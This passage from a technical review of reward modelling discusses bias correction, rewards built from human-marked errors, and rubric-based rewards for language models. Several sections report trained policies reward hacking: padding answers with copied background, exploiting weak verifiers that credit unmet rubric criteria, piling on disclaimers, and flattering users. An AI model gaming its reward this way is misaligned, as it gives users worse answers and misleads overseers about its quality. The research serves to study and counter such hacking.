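$$w' = w - \lambda\,\frac{w^\top C}{C^\top C}\,C$$

With $\lambda = 1$, moving along $C$ no longer affects the score. For example, if $h$ has two dimensions, $w$ is (2, 1) and $C$ is (0.6, 0.8), then $w'$ is (0.8, −0.6). The correction reduces the weight on the first dimension from 2 to 0.8, which can remove something useful if that dimension also carries information about accuracy. Liu and colleagues therefore choose $\lambda$ separately for each attribute and limit how much accuracy the reward model may lose on ordinary preferences. For a new dataset, they apply the corrections for the attributes that most affect its scores, which doesn't require knowing which answers people preferred.

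They tested five reward models on three benchmarks designed to expose such biases. The correction raised average accuracy from 52.5% to 60.8% on the hard part of RM-Bench, from 32.8% to 50.8% on Arena-StyleConflict and from 67.0% to 73.9% on JudgeBiasBench. Fine-tuning the reward models on the rewrites helped less (54.5%, 37.0% and 70.5%). On the hard part of RM-Bench, the better answer is concise and the worse one is detailed, so weakening a preference for length is bound to help. The final score on Arena-StyleConflict is close to chance, so the correction there mostly removed a harmful preference without replacing it with a good one.

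Rewrites are also hard to control completely. Liu and colleagues train part of their network to capture changes common to all rewrites, such as the rewriting model's tendencies. This doesn't help with changes specific to one attribute. For example, a longer version of an answer usually contains more claims, some of which may deserve a higher reward.

Liu and colleagues then used one of the reward models, based on Mistral 7B, to train two policies. Claude Sonnet 5 judged the results:

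| Policy | Reward | Quality (1–10) | Unnecessary verbosity | Sycophancy | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None (before training) | 4.24 | 0.53 | 0.06 | 274 |
| | Original | 4.29 | 0.74 | 0.08 | 331 |
| | Corrected | 4.53 | 0.58 | 0.04 | 285 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | None (before training) | 3.85 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 301 |
| | Original | 4.02 | 0.70 | 0.11 | 318 |
| | Corrected | 4.01 | 0.55 | 0.03 | 291 |

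The corrected reward reduced padding and flattery in both policies, with no sign that the pressure had simply moved from one to the other. But quality improved for only one policy, even though this reward model's accuracy had risen by 11, 36 and 13 points on the three benchmarks.

### Why higher accuracy need not improve selection

Best-of-$n$ sampling uses only the top-ranked output, whereas pairwise accuracy counts every comparison equally. Suppose a reward model ranks 16 candidate answers, which form 120 pairs. If it puts the worst answer first and ranks the other 15 correctly, it gets 105 pairs right, an accuracy of 87.5%, but always selects the worst answer. A model that puts the best answer first and orders the rest at random always selects the best answer, even though it gets only 67.5 pairs right on average, an accuracy of about 56%.

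Benchmarks also consist mostly of answers from other models, whose mistakes may differ from those of the policy in use. The reinforcement-learning runs in *Diffusion Reward Models* show how misleading a single benchmark can be. All three policies started from the same model, which scored 59.4 on MT-Bench, used here as a test of the policy's own answers:

| Reward model | RewardBench 2 | Average of six scores | Trained policy on MT-Bench |
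|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM | 66.5 | 62.3 | 71.5 |
| Diffusion model, 19 attributes | 65.6 | 66.2 | 74.8 |
| FsfairX | 62.9 | 64.3 | 73.6 |

The reward model with the best score on RewardBench 2 produced the worst policy. Ranking the three reward models by the average of six scores gave the right order, but a random ranking would be right one time in six.

Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, studied the problem in models that describe images. They took a caption such as "two brown horses beside a red fence", changed one fact (the fence becomes blue), and trained a reward model to prefer the original. Since the two captions have the same author, style and length, the reward model has to learn from the changed fact.

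They then trained one version on edits that CLIP, an older model for matching images with text, could detect easily, and another on edits that it could hardly detect. The versions scored almost the same on one benchmark (59.7% and 60.3%). On another, one version scored 6.4 points higher in judging hallucinations, while the other scored 6.6 points higher in judging reasoning. Two reward models with nearly the same accuracy can therefore favour different attributes, and policies trained on them could develop different faults.

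Across several tasks, Li and colleagues found that benchmark accuracy didn't predict how much a reward model improved best-of-16 selection. On one set of hard questions, a reward model based on a 2-billion-parameter network chose the right answer 3.6 points more often than one based on an 8-billion-parameter network, even though the larger model had higher benchmark accuracy.

Training on the policy's own mistakes did improve the selection of captions. Li and colleagues used automatic checks to label the policy's outputs as right or wrong, and trained a reward model on 3,462 of the resulting pairs. When this model chose among 16 captions, the share of chosen captions that mentioned an object missing from the picture was 5.1 points lower than for the policy's default captions. Its accuracy on VL-RewardBench, a standard test for such models, was 61.5%, lower than the 66.9% and 68.2% of the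 two models trained on edited captions. The check that measured the improvement also supplied some of the training labels, and it detects only mentions of missing objects, so the chosen captions could have contained more errors of other kinds, such as wrong colours or positions.

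## Language models trained on human-marked errors

People can also mark mistakes in a policy's own answers, which gives the reward model both the type and the location of each mistake. Wu and colleagues ran the founding experiment on this kind of feedback in 2023. Their policy, T5-large, had under a billion parameters, so the experiment was small by present standards.

### Collecting the marks

The policy had to answer ambiguous factual questions using passages from Wikipedia. Wu and colleagues first fine-tuned it on 1,000 human-written answers. They then sampled one answer to each of about 2,850 other training questions, and 15 crowdworkers marked three types of error:

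| Error type | Piece that each label covers | Agreement between two workers |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text | Sub-sentence (sentences split at commas and semicolons) | 83% |
| Incorrect or unverifiable facts | Sentence | 92% |
| Missing information | Whole answer | 85% |

Workers highlighted the exact words at fault, but two workers rarely chose the same boundaries, so the researchers applied each mark to the whole sub-sentence or sentence. Percentage agreement includes agreement by chance. Workers agreed 85% of the time on missing information, but because they called 75% of the answers incomplete, this corresponds to a kappa of only 0.6.

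Workers checked facts only in text they hadn't already marked as irrelevant, so a sentence that was both false and irrelevant counted only as irrelevant. They also identified the passage sentences that contained the missing information and rewrote the answer to correct every error.

For comparison, the same workers also gave overall feedback. They saw four answers to each question and compared every pair, considering all the errors they could find but not marking them. Both tasks took about six minutes per question.

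### From marks to a reward

Wu and colleagues trained one reward model for each error type. The relevance model gives each sub-sentence +1 if it predicts no error and −1 if it predicts one. The factuality model does the same for each sentence, but also takes the passages as input. They left sentences with only relevance errors out of its training data because nobody had checked the facts in those sentences.

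The completeness model gives the whole answer a continuous score. The researchers trained it on pairs of answers that no one had compared directly. They used a program to find the passage sentences that each worker's corrected answer drew on. They then sampled four new answers from the policy and, in each pair, labelled the answer that drew on more of those sentences as more complete.

The policy's reward for producing token $t$ (a word or part of a word) is

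$$r_t = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{j=1}^{L_k} \mathbb{1}(t = T_j^k)\, w_k R_k(x,y,j) \;-\; \beta \log\frac{P_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{P_{\text{init}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

Here $R_k(x,y,j)$ is the score that reward model $k$ gives to piece $j$ of the answer, $L_k$ is the number of pieces, and $w_k$ is the attribute's weight. $T_j^k$ is the last token of the piece, and the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 at that token and 0 elsewhere, so each reward arrives at the end of its piece. The last term is the usual penalty for drift, which compares the probability of token $a_t$, given the text so far $s_t$, under the current policy and the original one. With overall feedback, the whole reward arrives at the answer's final token.

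In one of the paper's examples, someone asks whether water boils quicker at high altitudes. The policy's answer is that it takes longer, followed by an explanation that water boils at a lower temperature there. The factuality model classifies the first sentence as incorrect and the second as correct. The table uses the standard weights of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.3, and assumes a completeness score of 1.

| Reward arrives at | Relevance | Factuality | Completeness | Sum |
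|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of the first sentence | +0.3 | −0.5 | – | −0.2 |
| End of the second sentence | +0.3 | +0.5 | +0.3 | +1.1 |

The total is 0.9 before the drift penalty. The policy gets a negative reward right after the false sentence, even though the whole answer scores fairly well.

Adding up the scores can also reward padding. A true but irrelevant sentence with no commas gets 0.5 for factuality and loses only 0.3 for relevance, a net gain of 0.2. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) describes a reward that instead averages factuality over sentences, so an already accurate response gains nothing from another true sentence.

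### Accuracy of the reward models and quality of the answers

On held-out data, the completeness model ranked 70.9% of pairs correctly. The model trained on overall preferences ranked 57.2% correctly, despite having more than twice as many training pairs (14,981 against 6,821). Wu and colleagues take this as support for their view that overall judgements of long answers are more ambiguous and subjective. But the two models were predicting different labels. A program produced all the completeness labels by applying one rule, so they lack the disagreement between people found in the preference labels.

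The relevance model classified 69.6% of sub-sentences correctly, and the factuality model 77.8% of sentences. The factuality model's accuracy is modest, since about 68% of the training sentences had no factual error. Still, it detected more than 80% of the errors in sentences that answered the question directly, where most factual errors occurred.

The researchers then trained one policy on the three attribute rewards and another on the overall-preference reward. Workers checked both policies' answers to 200 test questions. The attribute-trained policy made fewer factual and relevance errors. Its answer was more complete in 19.5% of cases, less complete in 9.5% and tied in 71%, a gap that would arise by chance only about 1% of the time. The preference-trained policy made more relevance errors than the original policy.

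The result for overall quality is much less clear. Workers rated the attribute-trained policy's answer better in 61 cases (30.5%) and worse in 49 (24.5%), with 45% tied. If the two policies were equally good, a gap at least that large would occur about 30% of the time. But even a tie would be a respectable result, because the other policy was trained on overall preferences.

### Changing the weights and removing attributes

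Wu and colleagues trained policies with three different relevance weights, keeping the factuality and completeness weights fixed. The table shows the share of text that the reward models classified as free of each error, the average completeness score and the average length, presumably in tokens.

| Relevance weight | Relevant sub-sentences | Factual sentences | Completeness | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
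| 0.4 | 63.7% | 76.0% | −0.23 | 75 |
| 0.3 | 51.3% | 81.6% | 0.14 | 99 |
| 0.2 | 42.5% | 86.0% | 0.24 | 110 |

A lower relevance weight increases the reward for copying background from the passages. A true but irrelevant sentence with two sub-sentences has a net reward of −0.3 at the highest weight, −0.1 at the middle one and +0.1 at the lowest. Asked when France joined the American Revolution, the policy with a weight of 0.4 stopped after the 1778 alliance and the aid that followed. The policy with a weight of 0.3 also described Britain's declaration of war on France.

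Factuality improves partly because extra copied sentences reduce the share of false ones without correcting any. If sentences are about equally long in all three cases, an average answer contains about 18 tokens of false text at weights of both 0.4 (24% of 75 tokens) and 0.3 (18.4% of 99 tokens). The amount falls only at 0.2, to about 15 tokens.

Removing a reward completely had larger effects, shown here for the development set:

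| Rewards used in training | Relevant sub-sentences | Factual sentences | Completeness | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original policy) | 51.4% | 73.5% | 0.07 | 97 |
| All three | 51.6% | 82.5% | 0.27 | 102 |
| All but relevance | 24.9% | 77.1% | 0.74 | 179 |
| All but factuality | 71.6% | 64.0% | −0.18 | 78 |
| All but completeness | 56.5% | 79.9% | 0.12 | 94 |

Without the relevance reward, the policy copied long stretches of the passages and wrote answers close to the 200-token limit. Without the factuality reward, it answered directly but often falsely. For example, it gave the cost of raising the cruise ship Costa Concordia as $2 billion, which according to the passage was the cost of the whole disaster, including compensation to victims. Without the completeness reward, it wrote concise and mostly accurate answers that left out useful information.

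Removing the reward for relevance or factuality made that attribute worse than before training, as the theory of incomplete rewards predicts when attributes compete. Completeness still improved slightly without its own reward, probably because the factuality reward also encourages copying from the passages. These scores come from the same reward models used to train the policies, so they may exaggerate the gains on the attributes that were still rewarded.

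### Changing only the density

The question-answering experiment changed the attributes and the density together. In a separate experiment, Wu and colleagues kept a single attribute, toxicity, and changed only the density. They trained GPT-2 large to continue prompts that tend to provoke toxic text. Perspective, an automatic toxicity detector, gives a text $y$ a score $P(y)$ between 0 and 1. The overall reward was $1 - P(y)$, given once at the end. The sentence-level reward was the fall in toxicity after each sentence:

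$$R_j = P(y_1,\dots,y_{j-1}) - P(y_1,\dots,y_j)$$

Suppose the score starts at 0 and is 0.1, 0.7 and 0.6 after the first, second and third sentences. The sentence-level rewards are −0.1, −0.6 and +0.1, which add up to −0.6, while the overall reward is 0.4. For a given prompt, this sum and the overall reward always differ by the same constant, so they rank finished texts identically. The sentence-level rewards add only the information that the second sentence caused the problem.

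The sentence-level reward reduced toxicity considerably more than the overall reward did. The researchers sampled four continuations of each prompt and averaged the toxicity score of the most toxic one across prompts. This average fell from 0.192 to 0.130 with the overall reward and to 0.081 with the sentence-level reward, which also produced more fluent text. Perspective supplied both the rewards and the final toxicity scores, so people might not have noticed as large a difference.

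Results from machine translation are more mixed. *Fine-Grained Reward Optimization for Machine Translation using Error Severity Mappings* (Ramos, Almeida and colleagues, 2024) trained models with up to 9 billion parameters using rewards based on the output of an automatic error detector, with either one score per translation or one per word. Professional translators rated the two versions about equally on a test with short texts (62.2 out of 100 for the single score and 61.5 for word-level scores). On a test with longer texts, the word-level version scored 2.3 points higher, and the gains were clearest for the longest texts.

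The reward values mattered at least as much as their density. Ramos and colleagues got their best results by giving correct words a reward of 8 and words in minor, major and critical errors rewards of 4, 2 and 1. This raised the result on a standard automatic quality metric to 87.2, compared with 86.1 when the reward was a single score. Word-level rewards did worse than the single score under four other schemes, one of which gave correct words +1 and all errors −1, much like the relevance and factuality rewards in the question-answering experiment.

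Zhang, Dadkhahi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from others' mistakes*, come closest to isolating the effect of feedback density with human marks. They fine-tuned small translation models on about 30,000 translations per language pair in which professional translators had marked the errors. One version lowered the probability of each marked span, and the other lowered the probability of any translation that contained an error. For English to German, using the spans reduced an automatic error score from 3.16 to 2.88. For Chinese to English, it made almost no difference (3.99 and 3.97). Much of the benefit in German came from ignoring the text after the first error, since a good policy would seldom need to continue from a mistake.

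*Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model* (2025) reports that a reward model trained on whole answers is not a good substitute for one trained on segments when assigning rewards to short segments.

Denser rewards can also take more training time to compute than they save. In *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) rewarded a 1.5-billion-parameter model for each step of its solutions, estimating a step's value by sampling many ways to continue from it. The model improved faster per update than with GRPO, a common training method that gives every token in a solution the same credit. But the sampled continuations made up 91% of all generated tokens, and after equal training time the model was 7.8 percentage points behind the one trained with GRPO. The three reward models in the question-answering experiment added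 only about 1% to training time, so this objection applies to computationally intensive ways of getting dense rewards.

### Why the language and image results differ

In the image study by Collins and colleagues, attribute feedback predicted human ratings less well than overall feedback did. The two studies disagree less than they seem to, because both found nearly a tie when people compared outputs overall. The clear advantages in the language study are on the error types that its reward models had learned to detect. Several differences in design could explain the rest:

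| Difference | Image study | Language study | Tested separately? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of attribute labels | AI models | People | No |
| Link to the overall judgement | Researchers guessed which attributes mattered | Workers judged overall quality by the errors they found | Partly |
| Location of faults | Not recorded | Marked in the text | Yes, with mixed results |
| Weights | Fitted to overall ratings | Set by hand | No |
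| Evaluation | Mainly overall ratings and choices | Mainly the same error types as in training | Partly |

The link between the errors and the overall judgement may be the most important difference. When workers choose an answer by counting its errors, their preferences nearly follow a rule based on known attributes. Collins and colleagues tested such a rule in their second experiment, where the correct attributes helped and the wrong ones did serious harm. This result supports the explanation, but only for images and with labels from an AI model.

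Nobody has tested the hand-set weights against learned ones. Wu and colleagues fixed the factuality weight, tried various values for the other two, and chose a combination under which all three rewards rose during training. Setting the weights by hand avoids the distortions that noisy ratings cause in learned weights, but it left the researchers to decide how much relevance to give up for completeness. A direct test would fit the weights to the workers' overall choices and train another policy with them.

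The researchers could test the effect of the labels' source just as easily, by having an AI model mark the same answers for the same three errors and repeating the training with those marks. The evaluation explains part of the difference, since the advantage shrank when workers judged overall quality instead of single errors. The image study also asked about single attributes, but its reward model had learned to predict overall ratings rather than to improve each attribute.

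### Stronger models and noisier marks

In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B using passages that people had marked. Four annotators highlighted what they liked and disliked in 277 answers and chose reasons such as "too wordy" from a list. The model then rewrote each answer, fixing one disliked passage at a time. Each rewrite and the version before it became a preference pair, and the researchers trained the model on these pairs without a reward model.

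Human judges preferred the policy trained on human-marked errors to one trained on ordinary choices between answers. Its Elo rating was 1634 against 1465, which on the usual scale corresponds to winning about 73% of comparisons. The evidence is fairly thin, because there were only 263 comparisons between seven models, and the 95% interval for the difference in ratings runs from 4 to 247 points. Annotators took only 9% longer to choose an answer and mark errors than to choose alone (455 seconds per pair against 419).

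This success came even though annotators hardly ever highlighted the same spans for the same reasons and agreed only moderately on overall choices (a kappa of 0.47). CH-Wang and colleagues argue that different marks need not conflict, because nobody had to mark every fault. A rewrite can use a valid complaint that only one annotator made. A classifier trained on the same marks would struggle more, because it would treat every unmarked fault as acceptable text.

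Isolating each change added little. A policy trained on pairs of original answers and complete rewrites scored 1612, not significantly below the step-by-step version, so most of the benefit seems to come from having a much better answer to compare with. The study didn't test having the model rewrite its answers without human marks, so it doesn't show how much the marks contributed.

Models can mark errors more cheaply than people, but their marks can be poor. Zhang and colleagues asked Gemini 1.5 Pro to mark translation errors, and only 14% of the text it marked overlapped with professional translators' marks. Some of the disagreement may come from flaws in the human marks. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) found only moderate agreement between models and people on three marking tasks, but concluded that models make errors about as often as skilled crowdworkers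 do. According to *Enoki* (2026), annotators often highlight a whole phrase when only a small part of it is false, so a model that marks the error more precisely will appear to disagree with them.

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, offer evidence against finer factuality scores. They trained Qwen3-8B with two rewards based on automatic fact-checking. One checked an answer claim by claim and depended on how many claims the evidence supported. The other gave 1 if a verifier found no contradiction with the evidence anywhere in the answer, and 0 otherwise. AI models judged the results:

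| Reward | False claims in long answers | Answer quality (AlpacaEval) |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 61.9% | 54.7 |
| Claim by claim | 40.6% | 42.2 |
| Pass or fail | 37.5% | 53.9 |

The claim-by-claim reward encouraged true statements that were vague or irrelevant, because the policy could raise its score by adding them, as in the experiment without a relevance reward. With the pass-or-fail reward, the number of claims in a biography fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims hardly changed (8.8 and 8.6). Both rewards applied to the answer as a whole, so this comparison doesn't test localised feedback.

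A claim-by-claim reward can work better when combined with other rewards. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) added an AI model's rating of overall quality to the reward. The trained model's factual precision rose by 23.1 points on average, and it made 23% more factual statements without becoming less helpful.

However, leaving out relevance does not always cause trouble. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) reports that training a model on a factuality reward with and without a relevance term changed the scores for long answers by less than two points. Training lasted only 400 steps, which may have been too few for the policy to learn to exploit the missing term.

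## Language models trained on rubric criteria

The annotators in the previous experiments looked for the same types of error in every answer. A rubric instead lists yes-or-no criteria specific to the prompt, such as "names argon" rather than a general criterion like completeness. A verifier, usually another language model, judges which criteria a response meets, and the policy's reward is the weighted share of criteria met. People or models have to write the rubrics, but the verifier can then score any number of responses without new labels.

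### From criteria to a reward

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give a formula that also covers penalties. Let $w_k$ be the weight of criterion $k$, negative if the criterion describes something undesirable, and let $g_k$ be 1 if the verifier judges that the criterion holds and 0 if not. The reward is

$$R = \frac{\sum_{k:\,w_k>0} w_k\, g_k + \sum_{k:\,w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

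A response earns the weight of a positive criterion by meeting it and the weight of a penalty criterion by avoiding what it describes. Dividing by the total weight keeps the reward between 0 and 1, however long the rubric is. Here is an invented rubric for the atmosphere question, with one penalty:

| Response | Names nitrogen (+2) | Names oxygen (+2) | Names argon (+4) | Adds unrequested background (−2) | Reward |
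|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nitrogen, oxygen, carbon dioxide, with a passage on gravity | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | 4/10 = 0.4 |
| Nitrogen, oxygen, carbon dioxide | Yes | Yes | No | No | 6/10 = 0.6 |
| Nitrogen, oxygen, argon, with a passage on gravity | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 8/10 = 0.8 |
| Nitrogen, oxygen, argon | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | 10/10 = 1.0 |
| "I don't know" | No | No | No | No | 2/10 = 0.2 |

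"I don't know" gets 0.2 because it avoids the penalty. HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, instead subtracts penalties and divides by only the positive weights. Its formula would give 0 to "I don't know" and 0.25 to the first response. For any one prompt, the two formulas rank responses in the same order. They also have the same effect on training with GRPO, which standardises rewards across several responses to the same prompt, unless a developer rounds negative scores up to zero.

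The false claim about carbon dioxide does not lower the second response's score, because no criterion penalizes naming the wrong gas. The response gets 0.6, the same score as a response that named only nitrogen and oxygen would get.

### Early gains

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had language models write 7 to 20 criteria for each of about 40,000 medical and science prompts, using reference answers as a guide. They labelled each criterion essential (weight 1.0), important (0.7), optional (0.3) or a pitfall (0.9). They phrased the pitfalls positively ("The response avoids misinformation"), so no weight was negative.

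They then trained Qwen2.5-7B, with GPT-4o-mini as the verifier. In relative terms, the best version scored up to 31% higher on HealthBench and 7% higher on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, than a policy trained on GPT-4o-mini's overall ratings from 1 to 10. GPT-4o-mini also graded the HealthBench responses, so some of that gain may come from the policy learning to write responses that GPT-4o-mini scores highly. The smaller gain on GPQA-Diamond is more convincing because its questions have fixed correct answers.

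In a second experiment, they trained on 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others:

| Training signal | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Overall rating | 23.9% |
| Overall rating, with a reference answer for comparison | 31.7% |
| Rubric written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by a model from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Rubric written by people | 34.8% |

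Much of the improvement came from the reference answers. Giving the judge one raised the score by 7.8 points without any rubric, and turning it into a rubric added another 4.2. A rubric written without a reference answer did about as well as the reference answer alone.

For the results in the table, the judge read all the criteria and then gave one rating, so the reward could still reflect qualities outside the criteria. This did better overall than a weighted sum of separate verdicts. A fixed list of generic criteria, such as "response is concise", did worse than rubrics written for each prompt.

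In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues, 2025), a model wrote checklists for 130,000 real user instructions. For each instruction, it read responses of varying quality, then listed their possible failures as checklist items, each with a weight from 0 to 100. A larger model scored responses on every item, supplemented by a small program when code could reliably check the item (for example, whether a text contains three commas). The researchers used the weighted average of the scores to pick the better of two responses, and trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the resulting pairs.

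Checklists were the only training signal tested that improved results on all five benchmarks. On InFoBench, which measures how many of an instruction's requirements a response meets, checklists raised the score from 78.1% to 84.1%. Training with the same judge but no checklist lowered it to 76.1%, and ArmoRM raised it to 83.5%. On IFEval, where programs check the requirements, checklists raised the average from 77.3% to 78.6%, while ArmoRM lowered it to 76.0%. But on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, a reward model trained on overall preferences did much better than checklists. This fits the pattern in the image experiments, where separate criteria helped most when the instruction stated what mattered.

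Early versions of the policy sometimes wrote an overview of a response instead of the response itself. Viswanathan and colleagues interpreted this as reward hacking. To every checklist, they added a maximum-weight criterion that required a direct answer without excessive or off-topic material. Wu and colleagues' policy had similarly filled its answers with copied background when they removed the relevance reward.

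### When the verifier is wrong

A policy can earn an undeserved reward because the verifier misjudges a criterion or because the rubric leaves something out. Mahmoud and colleagues designed an experiment to separate the two causes. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct four times, once for each combination of prompt type (medical or science) and verifier (weak or strong). A panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then applied the same rubrics to the same responses. Because the criteria and weights are identical, any difference between the panel's score and the training reward must come from the verdicts on the criteria.

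The weak verifier was GPT-4o-mini, which agreed with the panel on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria before training. The strong verifier, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed with the panel on 92% of criteria in both domains but costs much more to run.

To follow the effect of verifier errors over time, the researchers defined an exploitation rate:

$$E(t) = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, N_k(t)\, J_k(t)}{\sum_k w_k\, N_k(t)}$$

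The sums run over all criteria of all test prompts. $N_k(t)$ is 1 if the verifier credits criterion $k$ at checkpoint $t$ but did not at the previous checkpoint, 25 training steps earlier. $J_k(t)$ is 1 if all three panel models reject the criterion. For example, if the verifier has newly credited criteria with weights of 5, 3 and 2, and the whole panel rejects the first, the exploitation rate is 50%. A criterion that only two panel models reject doesn't count as exploited, which keeps the estimate conservative.

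| Verifier | Exploitation rate in medicine | Exploitation rate in science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

Most of the policy's apparent improvement late in training with the weak verifier was therefore not real. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed the same rise of about 25 points in medicine.

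The rate is an imperfect measure of exploitation because it can rise even when the policy isn't exploiting the verifier. A verifier that makes random mistakes will credit some criteria by luck at one checkpoint and not at the one before. As genuine improvements run out, these lucky credits become a larger share of the new ones. The rewards are better evidence of exploitation. GPT-4o-mini's scores kept rising through the medical run, while the panel's rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and then slipped to 0.36. On HealthBench, with GPT-4.1 as the grader, the policy's score rose from 21.4% to 29.3% at step 200 and fell to 27.7% by step 450. The policy trained with the strong verifier reached 31.9% and ended at 31.6%.

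Verifiers made three kinds of mistakes about equally often. They marked a criterion with several parts as met when the response satisfied only some of them, treated something the response implied as if it had been stated, or accepted a related idea in place of the required one. The weak verifier made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, in nearly the same proportions.

In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) tested how often verifiers give credit for missing content. They took 1,000 responses that had earned credit for a criterion and had GPT-5.5 delete everything that met it, leaving only general statements. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit 82% of the time, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini 70%. In one example, the criterion required the model to ask where a patient lived. The response said only that guidelines differ by region, but got full credit.

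The strong verifier's remaining errors are harder to interpret. Mahmoud and colleagues compared all the models with medical and science experts on about 6,400 judgements, using a measure on which 100 is perfect agreement. GPT-4o-mini scored 75 to 76. GPT-OSS-120B scored 80, within the panel members' range of 79 to 81, so some of the credits that the panel rejected may have been correct. The comparison also used answers from older models, not from the trained policies.

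Running a panel at every checkpoint is expensive, so the researchers also looked for a warning sign that needs no verifier. They gave the policy the rubric as part of its instructions, sampled responses $o$, and compared how probable the same policy found those responses with and without the rubric:

$$\Delta = \text{average of } \big[\ell_{\text{without}}(o) - \ell_{\text{with}}(o)\big]$$

where $\ell$ is the average log-probability per token. $\Delta$ is normally negative and moves towards zero as the policy learns to answer as if it had seen the rubric. It closely tracked the panel's score in all four runs (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97) and peaked within 100 steps of it. The weak verifier's reward gave no reason to stop before the end.

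The same test showed that the policy had learned little of the rubric. Before training, the medical model scored 0.75 with the rubric in its instructions and 0.25 without it. Training with the weak verifier never raised the score without the rubric above 0.38. Part of the gap between the scores with and without the rubric arises because many criteria contain the facts that a good answer needs.

### When the rubric is incomplete

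Accurate verdicts did not prevent the policy from getting worse. For the medical policy trained with the strong verifier, Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare responses from before and after training on 500 prompts. Using the rubrics, the judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. Without them, they preferred the original on 78.4%. Their average ratings without the rubrics, from 1 to 7, were:

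| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The researchers attribute this to the rubrics mostly rewarding a response for including things. Presence criteria, such as "Lists at least three symptoms of X", made up 90.2% of the weight. Absence criteria, which require a response to avoid errors or unwanted content, made up 8.6%. Listing the facts that belong in an answer is much easier than foreseeing every way it could be misleading or bloated.

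The policy's behaviour fits this account. Over training, the share of presence criteria that responses met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence criteria they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Safety disclaimers, which a model can add to almost any medical answer, rose the most, from 25.6% to 60.4%. The average response grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Conciseness and relevance had little weight in the rubric and competed with completeness. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem predicts that missing attributes will get worse under these conditions.

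But the experiment included no policy trained on rubrics with a different balance, so the causal explanation is untested. Mahmoud and colleagues point out that the decline was smaller on HealthBench prompts (4.64 to 4.41 overall), whose rubrics give absence criteria 22.5% of the weight. This is weak support for their explanation, because the policy was trained on the original rubrics, not HealthBench's. The smaller decline must have some other cause, such as the prompts.

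The judges were also models, and their instructions probably affected the result. They had to rate conciseness and relevance before giving an overall score, and to rate factual correctness by the number of false claims. On this scale, a long answer will score worse than a short one with the same proportion of errors. Among responses to the same prompt, those that met more presence criteria tended to contain more incorrect claims (a correlation of 0.20) but not to have a higher error rate (−0.01). A halo effect may have lowered the factual ratings further, since each judge gave all its ratings in one reply. The comparison with human experts covered only verdicts on individual criteria, so it can't confirm that people would prefer the original model.

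*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on rubrics in four domains and had two judge models compare its answers with the untrained model's, without a rubric. In medicine, both judges preferred the untrained model, in 66% and 94% of pairs. In writing, both strongly preferred the trained one. In science, one judge preferred the untrained model in 1% of pairs and the other in 90%. The reversal in medicine has therefore appeared in two studies, but it isn't a general property of rubric training, and the result can depend on the judge.

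Verifier quality still mattered a great deal. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical runs, the overall rating fell by 2.26 points with the weak verifier and 0.95 with the strong one. In the science runs, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively.

### Changing how criteria combine

Several research groups have proposed remedies that change how criteria are combined, which criteria count at each step, or the criteria themselves. Their gains can't be ranked because they come from different models, rubrics and tests.

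*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes the problem to the weighted sum, which lets a response make up for missing the most important point by covering easy ones. The researchers showed this before any training by editing answers to 300 medical cases. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key advice lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase could change it.

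Their alternative puts criteria into a few groups and gives credit for a group only if everything in it holds:

$$\tilde R = \frac{\sum_j W_j \prod_{i \in I_j} q_i}{\sum_j W_j}$$

$I_j$ is the set of criteria in group $j$, $W_j$ is their total weight, and $q_i$ is 1 if the response complies with criterion $i$. Suppose a group has three criteria of weight 1, and the policy becomes 10 percentage points more likely to meet one of them. Under a weighted sum, this always adds 0.1 to the expected weight earned. With grouping, if the criteria are independent, it adds 0.24 when the policy already meets each of the other two 90% of the time, but only 0.003 when it meets each of them 10% of the time.

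The full method, ProRubric, also has a model rewrite each group as one description and add a failure clause, which cancels the group's credit if, for example, the response delays urgent care. Two sets of HealthBench criteria measure the effects. Coverage is the score on criteria specific to each prompt, like the ones in training. Appropriateness is the score on a separate set written by physicians, which covers qualities such as whether an emergency referral is clear or buried in text.

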